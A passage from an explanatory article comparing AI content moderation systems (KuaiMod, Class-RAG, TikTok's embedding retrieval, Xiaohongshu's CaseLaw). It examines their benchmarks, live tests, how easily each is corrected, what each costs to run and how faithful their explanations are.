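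These results don't show that cases work better than rules, because neither prompt included Kuaishou's detailed written guidelines. The yes-or-no prompt only asked GPT-4o whether the video was "violative", and the other added only the list of categories. The researchers didn't test a prompt with retrieved examples either. They did show that training a model on thousands of labelled cases works far better than asking a general model from 2024 a bare question.

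### What comments add

KuaiMod's input includes a video's most popular comments, up to 20 in the published examples. The comments can supply facts that the video lacks. If the burnt cake appeared in a video and the top comment read "This is my sister's bakery, please stop", the model would learn that a real person was the target. Comments also show how viewers took a joke.

Comments arrive only after people have watched the video, so they can't help with a decision at upload. A hostile crowd can also fill a harmless video's comments with complaints. On the benchmark, comments may give away part of the answer, because the researchers chose some of the harmful candidates based on negative comments from viewers. Lu and colleagues report no test of KuaiMod without comments, so we don't know how much comments contributed to the 92.4 percent.

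### Why a fall in reports isn't accuracy

In a live test, Kuaishou compared users whose feeds KuaiMod had filtered with users whose feeds it hadn't. User reports fell by 24.3 percent on Nebula, a lightweight version of the app, and by 19.0 percent on its Featured feed. Lu and colleagues summarise this as a 20 percent reduction. Daily users and total viewing time changed by less than 0.02 percent, so the filtering didn't noticeably drive people away.

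KuaiMod judged only videos that users had already reported more than five times, and the platform stopped promoting those it found harmful. Removing heavily reported videos lowers the number of reports even if the verdicts are random. If such videos would otherwise draw 40 percent of all future reports, removing a random half of them would cut reports by about 20 percent. Removing all of them would cut reports by 40 percent, so a less accurate moderator could easily achieve a larger reduction by removing more videos.

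Users also report things that break no rule, so Lu and colleagues train KuaiMod on some videos that users objected to but reviewers found acceptable. To measure accuracy in the live test, reviewers would have to check samples of both the removed and the remaining videos. *UNIVID* (2026), which describes another short-video platform's system, at least reports both kinds of error, with missed violations down 42.7 percent and wrongful removals down 37.0 percent from the previous system.

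### Class-RAG's editable library

Meta's system, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024), is older and handles only text. It was built to screen requests to AI image generators, not social media posts. Its library holds 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe requests, each with a label and a short explanation. For each new request, the system retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples and passes them to a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which classifies the request as safe or unsafe.

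This is a quota, like the one that probably caused much of the over-flagging on Bluesky. But Chen and colleagues trained the model on prompts of this same form, so it could learn that the presence of two unsafe examples is not in itself evidence that the content is unsafe.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The system scored 1.000 on requests like those in its training data, as did the same base model fine-tuned without retrieval. Retrieval helped when the researchers disguised the requests with typos, odd spacing and similar tricks. The average score on these was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without it.

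The library mattered most on an unfamiliar dataset called I2P++:

| Examples given to Class-RAG | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| Four from the original library | 0.229 |
| Four, after adding 1,691 new examples to the library | 0.791 |

Using examples from a library that didn't cover the new material gave worse results than using no examples. Adding relevant ones more than tripled the score without retraining. This gain may overstate how well the system learned about harm. All the safe requests in I2P++ are ordinary photo captions from one source, so the new examples could have taught the system to recognise captions.

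Chen and colleagues then reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. This changed 99.5 percent of the safe requests to "unsafe" but only 12.3 percent of the unsafe requests to "safe", a difference they attribute to Llama's safety training. Editing the library therefore works well when an operator wants to block something new, but it is a poor way to stop the system from blocking harmless content, such as jokes about burnt cakes.

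### Later systems

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's simpler version for video. Staff or software pick "seed" videos from a harmful new trend, and the platform acts on new uploads whose embeddings are close enough to a seed. The system doesn't pass these examples to a language model. The encoder was trained on 430 million videos with a method much like retrieval-guided contrastive learning on memes.

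On three live trends, the system found 96 to 100 percent of the videos, while TikTok's classifier found about 1 to 2 percent. The company could respond to a trend within one day instead of an average of five, and its operating costs for handling trends fell by more than 80 percent. The classifier had never seen these trends, so the comparison mainly shows the value of reacting quickly. The offline tests used random videos as the harmless examples, and these are easier to tell from a trend than a news report about a dangerous stunt or a parody of it would be.

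The *CaseLaw* system from Xiaohongshu, published in November 2026, relies most directly on past cases to make decisions. A model called NoteCap first condenses each post into its main claim, topic, style of expression and most suspicious phrases, quoted word for word. The system embeds this text, finds the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases and takes a vote among them. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts only if the new post meets it. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

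Embedding the condensed text worked much better than embedding the original post. On a balanced set of safe and unsafe posts, the share of safe posts correctly recognised rose from 69 to 88 percent, and the share of unsafe posts from 65 to 85 percent. Evidently, changing the text being compared can recover some of what a similarity measure misses.

Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu (a different team from Kuaishou's) also tested what happens when the policy changes. The table shows recall averaged over the four risk levels:

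| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with policy in the prompt | 50% | 46% |
| Examples from a library that nobody updated | 65% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| Class-RAG | 79% | 66% |
| *CaseLaw*, with updated library | 84% | 83% |

Class-RAG's steep drop is surprising for a system meant to be corrected through its library. The classifier may have kept following its training, as it did in the reversed-label test. It's also unclear whether the library received the new labels, since this baseline is described only as having an editable library.

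The "training-free" approach still requires a lot of human labeling. NoteCap needed 100,000 annotated posts, and about 8,000 of the library's cases needed new labels after the policy change, if the changes were evenly spread. Staff can find candidates by keyword and similarity, but somebody has to decide how to label each one. The library also has to be kept balanced and varied. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.3 percent, and filling three-quarters of the library with near-duplicates lowered it by about as much.

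### Correcting a mistake, and paying for it

Class-RAG is faster to correct than KuaiMod. A new example takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how quickly the library's index updates, while Chen and colleagues say ordinary retraining takes days to weeks. KuaiMod narrows that gap by training daily on a few hundred cases. Its developers look for videos where the model disagrees with user feedback, have people decide the correct label, and train the model on the right and wrong reviews. This training can generalise beyond close copies of the corrected video, but it can also change other verdicts unintentionally, and it is harder to undo than a library edit.

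Running costs depend on how much the model reads and writes. KuaiMod reads no examples but writes out a review. On 48 consumer graphics cards, it handles 6.8 videos a second, or about seven seconds of one card's time per video. Even at an assumed dollar per card-hour, that is about a fifth of a cent. Class-RAG reads four short texts with their explanations and writes a single token. Both avoid the expense of the Bluesky experiment, where giving GPT-5.6 a hundred similar examples per post cost about 40 times as much as giving it the written policy. Majumdar and colleagues concluded that written instructions suit a large platform better than examples, but their conclusion applies to long prompts for models not trained for the task, not to a vote or a small trained classifier.

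### Whose reasons are they?

KuaiMod gives the fuller explanation, with a category and reasons. But it learned to give reasons from a model that had already been given the verdict, and such a model can produce reasons for almost any verdict. In Class-RAG's training data, for example, a request describing a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel is labelled "unsafe". The explanation, written by a model that had been told the label, is that surgery may glorify self-harm. An almost identical request about a surgeon's confident hand is labelled "safe", and its explanation cites the neutral, professional description.

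When deployed, Class-RAG gives no reasons for its verdicts, because it stops after one token to save time. An operator can still look at the four examples it retrieved, and the reversed-label test suggests how far to trust them as explanations. Reversing the examples' labels nearly always changed the verdict on safe requests, so the examples help decide it. The verdict on unsafe requests usually stayed the same, and citing the nearest unsafe example to explain it would then be misleading.

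*CaseLaw*'s explanation of a verdict is exact because the verdict depends only on the cases that voted. The library also stores a reason for each case, but these reasons are only for auditors and don't affect the vote. If nine cases of insults aimed at named users decided the verdict against the cake post, the record would identify those cases, but the system could not detect that the post names nobody.

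A moderation system can also retrieve rules instead of cases. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate speech system that looks up the relevant passages of a written policy and judges the content against them, so it can cite the rule it applied. This supplies the rule that a labelled post lacks, but not an example of how anyone applied it before. Courts normally have both rules and past cases, and Chen and Zhang see combining the two as the natural next step.
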